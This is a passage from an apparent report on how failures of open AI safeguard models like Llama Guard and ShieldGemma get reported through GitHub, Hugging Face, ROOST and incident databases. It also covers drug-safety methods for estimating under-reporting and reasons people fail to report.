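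The number of issues is a poor guide to a model's quality. Pan and colleagues excluded projects with 50 issues or fewer, explaining that some had so few because nobody was updating the project in response to reports. A low count may therefore mean that a model is neglected rather than reliable. They also counted issues by project rather than by model. Bart and RoBERTa, two language models from Facebook, each have 3,214 issues in their data, apparently because the company keeps both in one project. The total of 9,214 includes that figure twice.

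The Brazilian forum could paste its whole report into an issue, and a maintainer who wanted such reports could turn the 13 fields described earlier into a form. However, anyone could then read the student's message, which the forum might hesitate to publish even reworded.

### Hugging Face discussion pages

Each model on Hugging Face has a page with a "Community" tab, where anyone with an account can start a discussion or propose a change to the files. A discussion needs only a title and some text, and it can be about anything from a licence to a wrong label. The maintainer, Hugging Face staff or any other user may answer.

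The process can work well. In April 2024, a user named MarktHart reported a false block by Llama Guard 2 in *Given example code results in S1*. MarktHart had run the example code from the model's page and received S1, the category for violent crimes, when the right answer was "safe". MarktHart listed the graphics card and software versions, and noted that the model answered correctly when it stored numbers in the float16 format. The maintainers reproduced the failure and traced it to the way the example assembled the model's prompt. Another example, in Meta's code repository, worked as expected. Hugging Face's team corrected the faulty example on April 19, and MarktHart closed the thread.

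This report was unusually easy to investigate because MarktHart had used the maintainers' own example, so the maintainers could repeat the test without asking for a policy or private data. They could also correct the faulty file for future users, although anyone who had already copied the code still had the old prompt. A report should include both the number format and the prompt, because the remark about float16 on its own would have suggested that the number format was to blame.

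A report about ShieldGemma 2, Google's safeguard model for images, went less well. In about September 2025, Haulyn5 wrote in *Unexpected Warning When Loading google/shieldgemma-2-4b-it & Low Accuracy on Custom Dataset* that the model had classified only about half of a test set correctly. While loading the model, the software had warned that it could not find the output layer's weights and had filled them with new values. Haulyn5 asked whether this might explain the poor accuracy and listed five software and hardware versions. However, Haulyn5 did not describe the images or the policy, or say what share of the errors were misses rather than false blocks.

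The only reply called the warning "generally expected" and recommended training the model further on the user's own data. Nobody asked for an example or tried to reproduce the result. If the output layer did contain random values, every user with the same software would have had the problem, and the model might have given different answers each time someone loaded it. The fix would have been to correct the loading code. About six months later, another user opened a thread titled "Non-Reproducible Outputs Bug & Fix" on the same page. The two threads may describe the same fault, but nobody in Haulyn5's thread linked them.

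In another thread on Google's page for ShieldGemma 2, a user reported getting "nan" ("not a number") instead of scores for two of the model's three default policies. Other users suggested updating the software, and the official answer, which included an apology for the delay, confirmed that an older version of the software library had a known bug. Two people in the thread also gave different orders for the three scores, and the official answer did not specify the correct order. A deployer who guessed wrong could read the score for sexual content as the score for dangerous content.

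### What the discussion pages contain

The user with the missing scores had a solution, but the thread was still open in about June 2026, when Google's *shieldgemma-2-4b-it* page listed ten entries, nine of them open. Older snapshots of the Hugging Face pages for *shieldgemma-9b* and *Llama-Guard-3-8B* show similar numbers of entries, with far more of them closed.

| Model | Date of list | Entries | Still open | Replies to open entries | Open entries about wrong or invalid outputs |
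|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 (4 billion parameters) | About June 2026 | 10 | 9 | 18 | 4 |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | About December 2024 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | Apparently soon after its release in July 2024 | 11 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is based mostly on titles. It may miss some misclassification reports, because the two older lists do not show closed entries. The lists also mix discussions with proposed changes to files. They do not cover newer models such as Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, and the Llama Guard 3 list is too early to show how its maintainers handled reports over time.

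Even so, the ShieldGemma 2 page gives some idea of what maintainers receive. Eight of the nine open threads had at least one reply. The remaining five threads were about fine-tuning, prompts, documentation and how the model processes its inputs. No thread title mentioned a kind of content that the model tended to miss or wrongly flag, which is the information a maintainer would need to improve the weights.

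Larger studies suggest that this mixture is normal. In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) sorted 662 Hugging Face threads about 38 popular general-purpose models by topic. Access and licensing came up in 137 threads, running or deploying the model in 121, bugs and errors in 36, and bias and content moderation in four. The share of threads about wrong labels may be higher for safeguard models, whose users have more reason to discuss them. But anyone collecting reports of wrong labels from such pages would have to read through a great deal of other material.

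Most models also attract little discussion. Liu and colleagues began with 1,280 models that ranked high for downloads, likes or recent attention, and only 60 of them had 50 or more threads. The three safeguard models in the table would have fallen well below that threshold.

Someone could still monitor these pages from outside. *Lessons Learned from Mining the Hugging Face Repository* (Castaño, Martínez-Fernández and Franch, 2024) describes using the site's programming interface to collect discussions and file changes for more than 380,000 models, and training a classifier to sort the messages that accompany changes into corrections, improvements and adaptations. With the same method, a researcher could check how often a correction follows a complaint, as it did for MarktHart. Hugging Face does not keep past download counts, so researchers have to record them at regular intervals. Anyone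 who starts recording after a failure comes to light will have no record of how many people were downloading the model before then.

Some reports never reach the maintainer's page. In *Accuracy of llama guard looks to low*, a thread on a forum for students of an online course, someone posted test results for Llama Guard 3. It had caught 4 of 15 harmful prompts (26.7%) and wrongly flagged 4 of 8 harmless ones (50%). When a model flags harmless prompts at a higher rate than harmful ones, the setup or scoring is probably faulty, so these results may be weak evidence about the weights. Meta would still benefit from knowing that a course exercise was producing them, but its staff have no particular reason to read the forum.

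Useful information can also travel from a model's discussion page to developers who build on the model. Guardrails AI, which packages a small version of ShieldGemma for other developers, advises them to check one policy at a time because the model does not officially support several at once. It cites a discussion on that version's Hugging Face page. A user of the 9-billion-parameter version asked about checking all the policies at once on that version's own page. Because each size of a model has a separate page, the same problem can produce several threads that nobody connects.

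### The ROOST Model Community

ROOST, a non-profit that supports open safety tools, launched its Model Community alongside gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* describes the community as open to anyone and intended for researchers and practitioners who use open AI models to protect online spaces. OpenAI, the first partner, commits on its *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* page to incorporating users' feedback in future releases.

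The community is on GitHub, where ROOST asks members to post feedback about models in discussions and to use issues for suggestions about the community itself, such as a request for a new guide. Members can also talk to the makers of partner models in video meetings every two weeks, or chat on Discord, a messaging service. ROOST does not specify any fields for feedback. Its front page links to a security policy but does not describe a private way to report a wrong label.

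For the Brazilian forum, this is probably the best place to find people who understand the problem. A safety team at another company might have tried the same model in Portuguese. *Open Collaboration in Action*, by Chang, Jernite and Shen, describes a December 2025 hackathon where one team, with humanitarian aid in mind, tested how models performed when the policy or prompt was not in English. It is less certain that ExampleGuard's maintainer would see the report. ROOST helps partners gather feedback on their models and invites other model makers to take part, but those other makers have not committed to responding.

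Evidence can also become scattered when people discuss failures in several places. To prevent this, ROOST's *Platforms & Communication* requires members to document important outcomes on GitHub, because "If it's not on GitHub, it didn't happen." The rule covers outcomes rather than every complaint, and it only works if people follow it after a call or a chat. If a moderator mentions on Discord that a safeguard model missed something and nobody follows up, the public record may not include it.

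It is hard to tell how much feedback the Model Community receives. On December 11, 2025, ROOST's list of projects showed four open issues and one proposed change for it, but feedback about models belongs in the discussions, which are not counted in the list. By mid-2026, 114 people had bookmarked the project on ROOST's GitHub page, up from 69 in December. The hackathon drew 75 participants at a time when gpt-oss-safeguard had more than 40,000 downloads a month. Although downloads do not directly measure users, the community probably hears from only a small share of the people who run the model. According to ROOST, the community's priorities for 2026 were sample policies for particular harms and connections between models and ROOST's other tools, and did not include a common reporting form.

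Useful findings can stay with the deployer, as they did at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia. Early in 2026, its engineers tested the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard as a possible aid for moderators and wrote up the work in Wikimedia's public tracker. The entry, *Explore gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, gives the hash of the exact model snapshot and includes a complete test policy for spam. When ROOST's example server crashed, an engineer replaced one of its files and carried on, but the entry does not record whether anyone told ROOST. The engineers also concluded that they might need to run their own tests with Wikipedia's policies in each language, because OpenAI had expressed caution about its language tests.

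The entry contains more technical detail than the two ShieldGemma threads described above. Anyone can read it, but a maintainer would have to know it existed. Large deployers often have their own issue trackers and engineers who can work around a fault, so they may never share some of the best evidence.

### News-based incident databases

The AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor record events in which AI systems caused or might have caused harm. Volunteers contribute cases to the AI Incident Database, mostly from press coverage. The Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), relies mainly on software that finds and groups news articles. Researchers, journalists and officials read both, but neither is meant for repairing a particular model.

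Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, counted 1,200 incidents and 5,300 associated reports in the AI Incident Database in October 2025. The database therefore groups reports of the same event, with an average of more than four per incident, while issue trackers do this only when someone notices a duplicate. But the researchers warn that press coverage misses many minor events and overemphasizes famous ones.

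They tested the effect on self-driving cars, one of the few areas with better records. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report every collision to its Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. They compared the monthly number of collisions with the monthly number of self-driving incidents in the database. They describe the overlap as 85 months, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.

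The database recorded zero to four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two series was 0.123 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Because news can appear late, the researchers also shifted one series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, at a delay of two months, and none was statistically significant.

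They then applied the same rules to each series to sort every month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated". The two series agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

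Part of this poor result was inevitable. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in a phase called "no evidenced occurrence". The state's series never entered that phase, so the two could not agree. They agreed in 13 of the other 39 months, which is slightly better but still weak, since chance would have produced agreement in about a fifth of them. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the database, because its self-driving incidents include Tesla crashes in which a person was supervising the car and a few cases from outside California, and the state's collision reports would not cover all of these.

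Even with those allowances, the test suggests that changes in the number of news stories are a poor measure of how often a technology fails. Software found five abrupt changes in the state's records, but only two of them appeared in the database. The researchers suggest that the other three reflected events such as the disruption of testing during the pandemic.

Self-driving cars should also be an easier case than safeguard models. A collision happens on a public road, and bystanders can see which company's car was involved. A wrong label leaves no visible trace. The model in the earlier example made 280 errors in 10,000 messages, and no newspaper would report them one by one. The sender of a blocked message may not know that a model blocked it, and the reader of a threat may not know that a model should have caught it. If a miss contributes to a tragedy, journalists are likely to name the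 website and may never learn which safeguard model it used, let alone which version.

The Brazilian forum's report would probably never appear in either database, because nobody was physically hurt and the forum has good reason to keep the matter private. But the same weakness may affect other deployers.

Abraham and colleagues argue that news-based databases can still be useful, because experts can combine the stories with knowledge of an industry to draw conclusions that an automatic count cannot support. To show this, they set the state's data aside, excluded the Tesla cases and read the remaining accounts. They identified Waymo's first recorded incident in California in February 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise by June 2022, and Cruise's departure after an accident in October 2023. They say two of these events correspond to important shifts in the collision records.

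This is a plausible use of the database, but the demonstration is weaker than the statistical test. The researchers read the stories themselves, after they had already analysed the state's data, instead of using an independent panel. The two events involving Cruise came about six months and about two months after the nearest shifts in the records. The researchers say the method detected changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was.

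A news story about a safeguard model's failure may include details that a technical report rarely does, such as how a missed threat affected a school, what the moderators did and why other protections failed. A maintainer could use these details to judge the consequences of a known weakness, but could not use the number of stories to decide whether version 2 of its model was safer than version 1.

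### The channels compared

The table applies the same five tests to each channel. Some of the answers depend on how a maintainer has set up its pages.

| Channel | Version recorded? | Duplicates merged? | Private route? | Answer to the reporter? | Comparable across models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub issues | Only if the reporter includes it or a form requires it | By hand, usually within one project | Optional, and intended for vulnerabilities | Possible, but not guaranteed | No |
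| Hugging Face discussions | The page identifies the model, but not the copy or settings used | No, unless someone links the threads | No | Often, though it may come late or from another user | No |
| ROOST Model Community | Only if the reporter includes it | By hand | None described for wrong labels | Likely from other users; OpenAI has committed to using feedback | Not as counts, though several models can share one forum |
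| AI Incident Database | Rarely, because news stories seldom give it | Yes, several reports can share one incident | No, it publishes its entries | Not from the maintainer | Only for events that reached the news |
| OECD monitor | Rarely, for the same reason | Yes, it groups articles | No, it publishes its entries | Not from the maintainer | Only for events that reached the news |

GitHub is the easiest of these to improve. A maintainer could add a form that requires the file hash, policy and expected label, and provide a private address for reports that contain personal messages. MarktHart's case suggests that some maintainers respond quickly when they can reproduce a failure. Comparing models would also require Google, Meta and OpenAI to use the same codes for the same kinds of failure, and someone to collect the reports in one place. Even then, the collection would contain only the failures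 that people noticed and chose to report.

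## How many failures go unreported and how to estimate them

The under-reporting rate is the share of actual cases that never reach a reporting system. Safeguard models have no such rate yet because there is no common system for reporting their failures. Researchers have measured the rate for medicines many times, and deployers could copy several of their methods.

### What studies of medicines found

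*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%, so a typical system received about 6 of every 100 reactions.

To calculate such a rate, researchers need a count of reactions that does not depend on the reports. In the reviewed studies, they got one by searching intensively for reactions, often in hospitals or general practices, and then checked how many of those reactions had been reported to a local, regional or national system.

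The middle half of the estimates of unreported reactions ran from 82% to 98%. A regulator with 100 reports would infer about 560 actual reactions from the lower figure and 5,000 from the higher one.

In five general practice studies, doctors reported serious reactions more reliably than reactions overall. The median under-reporting rate was 80% for the more serious reactions and 95% for all reactions. In five hospital studies, the rate for serious reactions was still 95%. With only five studies in each setting, this difference between hospitals and general practices may be due to chance. In nineteen studies that looked for a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, the median under-reporting rate was 85%.

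In *Underreporting of suspected adverse drug reactions to newly marketed (“black triangle”) drugs*, Martin, Kapoor and colleagues (1998) used questionnaires to find reactions that doctors had suspected but not reported. British regulators marked new medicines with a black triangle and asked doctors to report every suspected reaction to them, however minor. The researchers surveyed doctors in England who had prescribed any of ten new drugs, asking which reactions they had suspected and which of those they had officially reported. The doctors listed 3,045 suspected reactions and said they had reported 275 of them, or 9%.

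| Type of reaction | Suspected | Reported | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious, not in the product information | 81 | 26 | 32.1% |
| Serious, already in the product information | 64 | 7 | 10.9% |
| Not serious, already in the product information | 1,443 | 94 | 6.5% |

When the product information already listed a reaction, doctors reported serious cases only slightly more often than minor ones. If deployers behave the same way, reports of a weakness may fall after a maintainer describes it in the model's documentation, even though the model still has the weakness.

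The 9% figure relies on doctors' own accounts. It also leaves out reactions that doctors never connected with the drug, so the share of all reactions that reached the regulator was probably lower.

### When the true count is uncertain

In *Evaluation of the Extent of Under-Reporting of Serious Adverse Drug Reactions*, Mittmann, Knowles and colleagues (2004) studied toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction that is hard to overlook because large areas of skin come away, as they would after a severe burn, and many patients die. Canada's monitoring programme received 25 reports of it from 1995 to 2000. Hospital discharge records suggested 674 cases, so doctors reported about 4%. Fourteen of the country's 22 burn centres answered a separate request and counted 250 cases, which would put the share at 10%.

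The figure of 674 cases is an estimate. Hospitals used one code for three related skin conditions and recorded 4,349 admissions under it. The researchers assumed that toxic epidermal necrolysis made up the same share of these admissions as it did of the reports on the three conditions, 15.5%. If doctors report it more readily than the milder conditions, there were fewer than 674 cases and more than 4% of them were reported.

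Mittmann and colleagues also cite a known incidence of 0.4 to 1.3 cases per million people per year. In a country of about 31 million, that would produce roughly 75 to 240 cases in six years, so 25 reports would be 10% to 34% of the total. Even at the highest of these rates, about two thirds of the cases would be unreported, but the reporting rate depends heavily on which case count is right.

Some hospitals report a much larger share of reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) cites an Australian hospital that reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions. In another Australian study, staff reported 43.7% of 222 severe allergic reactions to antimicrobial drugs, although these reports went to the hospitals' own systems.

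Reporting also differs between similar products. *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (2020) compared voluntary American reports with rates from medical records. The voluntary system captured 13% of cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, after influenza vaccine, but 76% after the vaccine for the 2009 influenza pandemic. Publicity about the pandemic probably made doctors more alert. Rule changes can have a similar effect. *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026) describes a plan, announced by the US health department in October 2026, that includes payments to doctors who report suspected vaccine injuries. If the payments work, reports will increase even if the vaccines cause no more harm than before.

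### From a wrong output to a report

A failure of a safeguard model becomes a report in four steps. The failure occurs, someone notices it, someone traces it to the model, and someone reports it. The share of failures that end in a report is therefore a product:

share reported = share noticed × share of those traced × share of those reported.

Misses and false blocks differ most at the second step. People whose messages are wrongly blocked usually notice and have a reason to complain, unless the service hides messages without telling them. When a threat gets through, its writer has no reason to complain, and its reader may not know that messages are screened or may leave the service without reporting it. The Brazilian forum learned of its miss only because another student raised the alarm.

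Moderators find false blocks when they review flagged messages, but nobody routinely reads the messages the model passes. A moderator who finds a missed threat may delete it and suspend the sender without asking why the model let it through.

Invented numbers show how much this could distort the reports:

| | False blocks | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that occur | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Someone notices | 400 | 40 |
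| Someone traces the failure to the model | 200 | 20 |
| Someone reports it | 20 | 2 |

The maintainer receives ten reports of false blocks for every report of a miss, although the two are equally common. If the maintainer responded by making the model more permissive, there would be more misses, which people rarely notice.

These steps also help interpret the medical studies. Martin and colleagues started with reactions doctors already suspected, so their 9% covers only the last step. A search of hospital records can also find reactions nobody had noticed or connected with a drug. Hazell and Shakir included studies regardless of method, so their median probably combines rates that cover different steps.

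The 94% figure applies to medicines and cannot be carried over to software. A patient with a bad reaction often sees a doctor, who may have a legal duty to report it. A safeguard model can misjudge thousands of messages a day without anyone reviewing them, which could make its under-reporting rate higher. On the other hand, a deployer can log every decision and rerun the same message, which a doctor cannot do with a patient. Even for medicines, the rate is uncertain. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, published in 2026, calls the extent of under-reporting unknown and cites an estimate from 2006.

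### Estimating from two overlapping lists

Zoologists developed a method called capture–recapture to count wild animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then later catch a second group. If a fifth of the second group have marks, the first catch probably included about a fifth of the population. Researchers can use the same reasoning with any two lists that partly overlap. For example, *Estimating the Total Number of Residential Fire-Related Incidents* used it to estimate the number of house fires in the Australian state of New South Wales.

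Rolland, Garnier and colleagues (2021), in *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, used capture–recapture at a French hospital. Specialists reviewed more than 3,600 hospital stays from 2017 and 2018 and found 460 in which a drug had injured the patient's kidneys. The national reporting system had 67 such cases from the hospital, and 59 of them were also among the 460. The researchers estimated the total with Chapman's formula, which *Propensity score weighting for addressing under-reporting in mortality surveillance*, a study of unreported deaths in China, writes as

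N = (M + 1)(n + 1) / (m + 1) − 1,

where M is the number of cases on the first list, n the number on the second and m the number on both. For the French hospital, this gives 461 × 68 / 60 − 1, or about 521 cases, with a 95% interval of 480 to 563. The reporting system had therefore received 12.9% of the cases.

The specialists' review was essential because the hospital had entered a code for a drug reaction in only 80 of the 460 stays, and a search for that code alone would have missed most of the cases.

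Now suppose that a public tracker for a safeguard model lists 40 distinct failures, and that an independent audit of the same version finds 50. Eight are on both lists. A "distinct failure" here has to mean a recurring weakness, such as missing indirect expressions of suicidal thoughts in Portuguese. The tracker and the audit draw on different messages and would hardly ever share an individual one. Chapman's formula gives

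N = (41 × 51) / 9 − 1 ≈ 231.

The two lists together contain 40 + 50 − 8 = 82 distinct failures out of an estimated 231, so about 149 remain undiscovered. The tracker has 40 of the estimated 231, an under-reporting rate of about 83%. The estimate is rough because the lists share only eight failures, and an approximate 95% interval for the total is 116 to 347. It also doesn't measure how often each weakness causes errors, so a model with 231 rare weaknesses may make fewer errors than one with 10 common ones.

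### When the two lists are not independent

The formula assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make a failure more likely to appear on the other. This is doubtful for safeguard models, because users and auditors tend to test similar content. Both may test mostly in English and concentrate on threats and hate speech. They would then find many of the same failures, which makes m larger and the estimate smaller.

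The bias can be severe. Suppose the model has 150 weaknesses in English and 1,000 in other languages. The tracker lists 30 of the English ones and 10 of the others, and the audit finds 40 and 10. If the two lists are independent within each group, they should share 30 × 40 / 150 = 8 English weaknesses and almost none of the others. The tracker's total is again 40, the audit's is 50, and the overlap is 8. The formula therefore still gives 231, but the true number is 1,150.

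Rolland and colleagues' data show signs of a similar problem. Doctors were more likely to report severe cases. They also reported half of the cases involving one antibiotic combination but few of those involving diuretics, whose effect on the kidneys is well known. If the hospital's records also captured severe cases more completely, the true total was higher than 521. Any underestimate was probably modest, because the records contained 59 of the 67 reported cases.

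Missed matches can instead make the estimate too high. In the Canadian study, the researchers found only three possible matches between the 25 reports and the burn centres' 250 cases, partly because the reports were incomplete. Chapman's formula would give about 1,630 cases from these figures, more than twice the estimate from hospital records. If people describe the same weakness of a safeguard model in different words and nobody connects the descriptions, the overlap will also appear too small. The version, policy and language fields described earlier would make matching easier.

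Both lists should also cover the same model version and period, since a new release may remove some weaknesses and add others. Analysts can make separate estimates for each language or type of content if the overlaps are large enough. They can also add a third source, such as users' appeals against blocked messages. *Invasive Pneumococcal Disease in Tuscany Region, Italy, 2016–2017* combined three sources in a statistical model that allowed for dependence between any two of them. Such a model cannot correct for types of failure that none of the sources could find, such as errors in a language nobody tested.

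### Sampling the messages that a model passed

A deployer can estimate misses more directly by reading a random sample of the messages the model passed. Suppose a forum's model passes a million messages in a month. Staff choose 2,000 at random, label them without seeing the model's scores, and find 6 that break the policy. The estimated miss rate is 6 in 2,000, or 3,000 misses for the month.

Because six is a small number, another sample could easily have contained three misses or ten. The 95% interval runs from roughly 1,100 to 6,500 per million. In a sample of this size, there is only about a 2.5% chance of six or more misses if the true rate is 1,100, and about the same chance of six or fewer if it is 6,500.

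If the forum received 12 complaints about different misses that month, its estimated under-reporting rate is 1 − 12/3,000, or 99.6%. The ends of the interval give rates of 98.9% and 99.8%.

At this rate of underreporting, rare weaknesses are much more likely to go unreported than common ones. If each miss has a 0.4% chance of leading to a report, the chance that nobody reports a weakness that caused *n* misses is 0.996^*n*. That chance is about 2% for a weakness that caused 1,000 misses and about 82% for one that caused 50. Voluntary reports can therefore reveal a common weakness, though they give little idea of its size, while a rare one may remain unknown for months. The calculation assumes that people are equally likely to report every miss, which is too optimistic for messages such as the Brazilian student's.

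A larger sample narrows the interval slowly. If staff read 8,000 messages and found 24 misses, the estimate would still be 3,000 per million, with an interval of about 1,900 to 4,500. If they found no misses in 2,000 messages, the true rate could still be 1,500 per million, since a model with that rate would produce this result about 5% of the time.

When violations are rare, readers' mistakes also matter. If they wrongly labelled one in 1,000 allowed messages as a violation, about two of the six apparent misses would actually be allowed messages. A second person should check every message the first reader labels a violation, which adds little work because there are few of them.

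Staff could find more misses per hour by reading only messages that scored just below the threshold. Those messages are useful for improving the model, but they cannot give the overall miss rate, because the model scores some disallowed messages much lower, as it did the Brazilian student's. A deployer who wants to improve the model and estimate the overall rate can sample the messages just below the threshold separately from the lower-scoring ones, then weight each group's miss rate by the number of messages in that group.

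### How medicine searches for harm

Sampling passed messages is a form of active surveillance, which means looking for failures or harms in a defined group without waiting for reports. Martin and colleagues took their data from prescription event monitoring, a British active surveillance programme. The Prescription Pricing Authority, which handled prescription records, identified every patient in England who had received a selected new drug. The Drug Safety Research Unit in Southampton then sent each prescriber a form asking what had happened to the patient. Because the unit knew who had received the drug, it could calculate how often events occurred among the patients whose doctors replied.

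*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* (Suling and Pigeot, 2012) describes two other programmes, both in the United States, that use existing medical data. The Vaccine Safety Datalink began studying vaccine side effects in electronic health records in 1990. The FDA started the Sentinel Initiative in 2007 to monitor drugs through health records and insurance claims, aiming to cover more than 100 million people. These records include people who took a drug and had no problem, whereas voluntary reports cover only those who became ill. But doctors enter many diagnoses to get insurers to pay, so researchers need to check these against medical charts. Researchers also can't be sure from a pharmacy's dispensing record that the patient took the drug.

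During the Covid-19 vaccination campaign, the Vaccine Safety Datalink monitored 23 serious outcomes by comparing people at different times since vaccination. In an example from the Health Care Systems Research Network (HCSRN, 2023), someone vaccinated on May 30 develops myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, on June 3. Analysts compare people who are 1 to 21 days past vaccination on that date with people who are 22 to 42 days past it, such as someone vaccinated on May 3. They match the two groups by age, sex, race and location. If the vaccine causes myocarditis soon after the injection, cases should be more common in the first group.

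Active surveillance does not replace voluntary reports. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared the two for a glaucoma medicine. The manufacturer followed 246 patients in Peru by telephone and recorded 94 reactions. In other Latin American countries, where it had sold about 195 million daily doses, it received 75 voluntary reports. Per daily dose, the calls found reactions about 16,600 times as often. The comparison is rough because the company did not know how many of the doses it sold were used. All the reactions found by telephone were mild, and four fifths were eye irritation. The voluntary reports covered 36 kinds of reaction, compared with 11 from the calls, and included two serious cases. Surveillance of a small group of patients, like a small trial, can easily miss a rare reaction.

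### What deployers could copy

A deployer could read a random sample of passed messages every month and record the model version, the number of messages screened and the number of misses found. It would then have an estimate of its miss rate and a known exposure.

When a new version appears, the deployer could run it alongside the old one for a week. Both versions would classify the same messages, whereas the Vaccine Safety Datalink has to compare different people. To learn which version is right more often, staff would need to read only a sample of the messages on which the two disagree. This method cannot find misses that both versions share, so it would supplement the monthly sample.

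Maintainers could adapt prescription event monitoring by inviting deployers to register and sending them a short questionnaire every few months. Maintainers have no equivalent of the prescription records that identified every patient, so they would be surveying only volunteers. Companies with large safety teams would probably be more willing to join than small forums, and their results might be better than average.

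Labelling would be the main expense. At 30 seconds a message, a sample of 2,000 takes about 17 hours. Equally precise estimates in five languages would take about 83 hours and require competent readers of each language. Some messages would be distressing to read. A second AI model could do the first round of labelling more cheaply, but it might make the same mistakes as the safeguard model, so people would still have to read a random sample of the messages that both models passed.

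The loss of privacy is harder to reduce. In the example above, strangers would read 2,000 messages, of which 1,994 broke no rule and had drawn no complaint. A deployer should tell users about the practice, mask names before anyone reads the messages, limit who has access and delete the sample after labelling. For private conversations, it may be better to ask for volunteers. V-safe, a vaccine programme of this type, asks for reports through mobile apps (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2025). However, volunteers are not a random sample, and people who send threats are unlikely to sign up.

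The maintainer needs only the totals for each version, policy and language, along with the number of messages screened, so deployers can keep the messages themselves.

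## What makes people report

In 1976, William Inman, a British drug safety specialist, listed the reasons why doctors fail to report suspected adverse drug reactions, which he called the "seven deadly sins". Inman later revised the list and other researchers have added to it, so it now has well over seven entries. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) uses the list to sort the findings of 65 studies from 36 countries. It updates a review that the same group published in 2009. Aung and colleagues give most of the older figures.

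| Reason | Meaning | Studies that mention it, 2009 | Studies that mention it, 2023 | Average share of respondents, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Not knowing what, where or how to report | 95% | 86% | 38% |
| Lethargy | Lack of time or interest, putting it off, forgetting | 77% | 85% | 33% |
| Complacency | Believing that only safe drugs reach the market | 47% | 46% | 29% |
| Diffidence | Fear of looking foolish over a mere suspicion | 72% | 45% | 27% |
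| Insecurity | Believing that nobody can tell whether the drug was the cause | 67% | 34% | 34% |
| No form | Having no reporting form to hand | Not given | 34% | 37% |
| Legal fears | Fear of a lawsuit or investigation | 24% or 64% | 29% | 20% |
| Indifference | Believing that one case adds nothing to medical knowledge | 67% | 28% | 24% |
| No payment | Expecting a fee or reward | 11% | 22% | 22% |
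| No obligation | Seeing reporting as someone else's job | Not given | 18% | 21% |
| No feedback | Hearing nothing after earlier reports | Not given | 9% | 29% |

The two columns show how many studies mention each reason, not how many people gave it. Ignorance appears in 86% of the newer studies, but on average only 38% of the people in those studies gave it as a reason. A reason can also look rare because few researchers asked about it. Only six of the 65 studies mention a lack of feedback, but in those six it was about as common an answer as complacency, which appears in 30 studies.

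García-Abeijon and colleagues conclude that little has changed since 2009, although diffidence and indifference appear in a much smaller share of the newer studies. That drop is hard to interpret because the older studies came mostly from Europe and the newer ones mostly from Asia and Africa, and because few questionnaires used Inman's categories, which left the reviewers to sort the answers themselves. The sources also disagree about legal fears in 2009, which Aung and colleagues put at 24% and García-Abeijon and colleagues at 64% (29 of 45 studies).

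### Stated reasons and actual behaviour

Nearly all of these figures come from questionnaires. Response rates ranged from 16% to 100%, and none of the 65 studies described the people who did not answer. People who ignore a questionnaire about drug safety probably ignore reporting forms too, so the surveys may have missed many of the least willing reporters. Some respondents may also have blamed a lack of time because that is easier to admit than not caring.

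*Predictive Factors of Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions among Community Pharmacists* compared 277 Korean pharmacists who reported reactions with 621 who did not. Both groups complained about lack of time and lack of payment to a similar extent. The pharmacists who did not report were much more likely to say that they didn't know how, that the procedure was complex, or that they worried about the pharmacy's liability. Part of this difference may be an effect of reporting rather than a cause, since anyone who has filed a report has learned how to do it.

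The other study, *Medical students as adverse drug event managers*, asked about particular cases. Teams of students in a Dutch project found 65 reactions, and the patients' doctors agreed that every one was worth reporting. When researchers asked why they hadn't reported them, the doctors gave 146 reasons for 56 of the reactions. Almost half of the reasons were excuses of the kind Inman called lethargy, and 33 were forms of indifference. Nobody mentioned money or lawsuits, though doctors may not like to admit a fear of being sued. The answers suggest that many people don't report a problem even when they think a report would be useful.

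Respondents cite legal fears more often when researchers ask about a profession in general. In *Adverse drug reaction reporting by community pharmacists in the Greater Accra Region*, about a quarter of 210 Ghanaian pharmacists said fear of legal consequences contributed to under-reporting, and about as many named bad publicity for their pharmacy. Far more, 66%, named missing forms. Bad publicity could drive customers away from a pharmacy, and also from a company that runs a safeguard model.

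Patients give similar reasons for not reporting. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) found ignorance to be a factor in ten of 13 studies, and complacency and lethargy in six each. Some patients thought reporting was the doctor's job, or saw no point once the reaction had passed. In three of the studies, people with more education were more likely to report. *Factors affecting patient reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Al Dweik, Stacey and colleagues, 2017) found that patients who did report mainly wanted to spare others the same experience.

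### Trials of training

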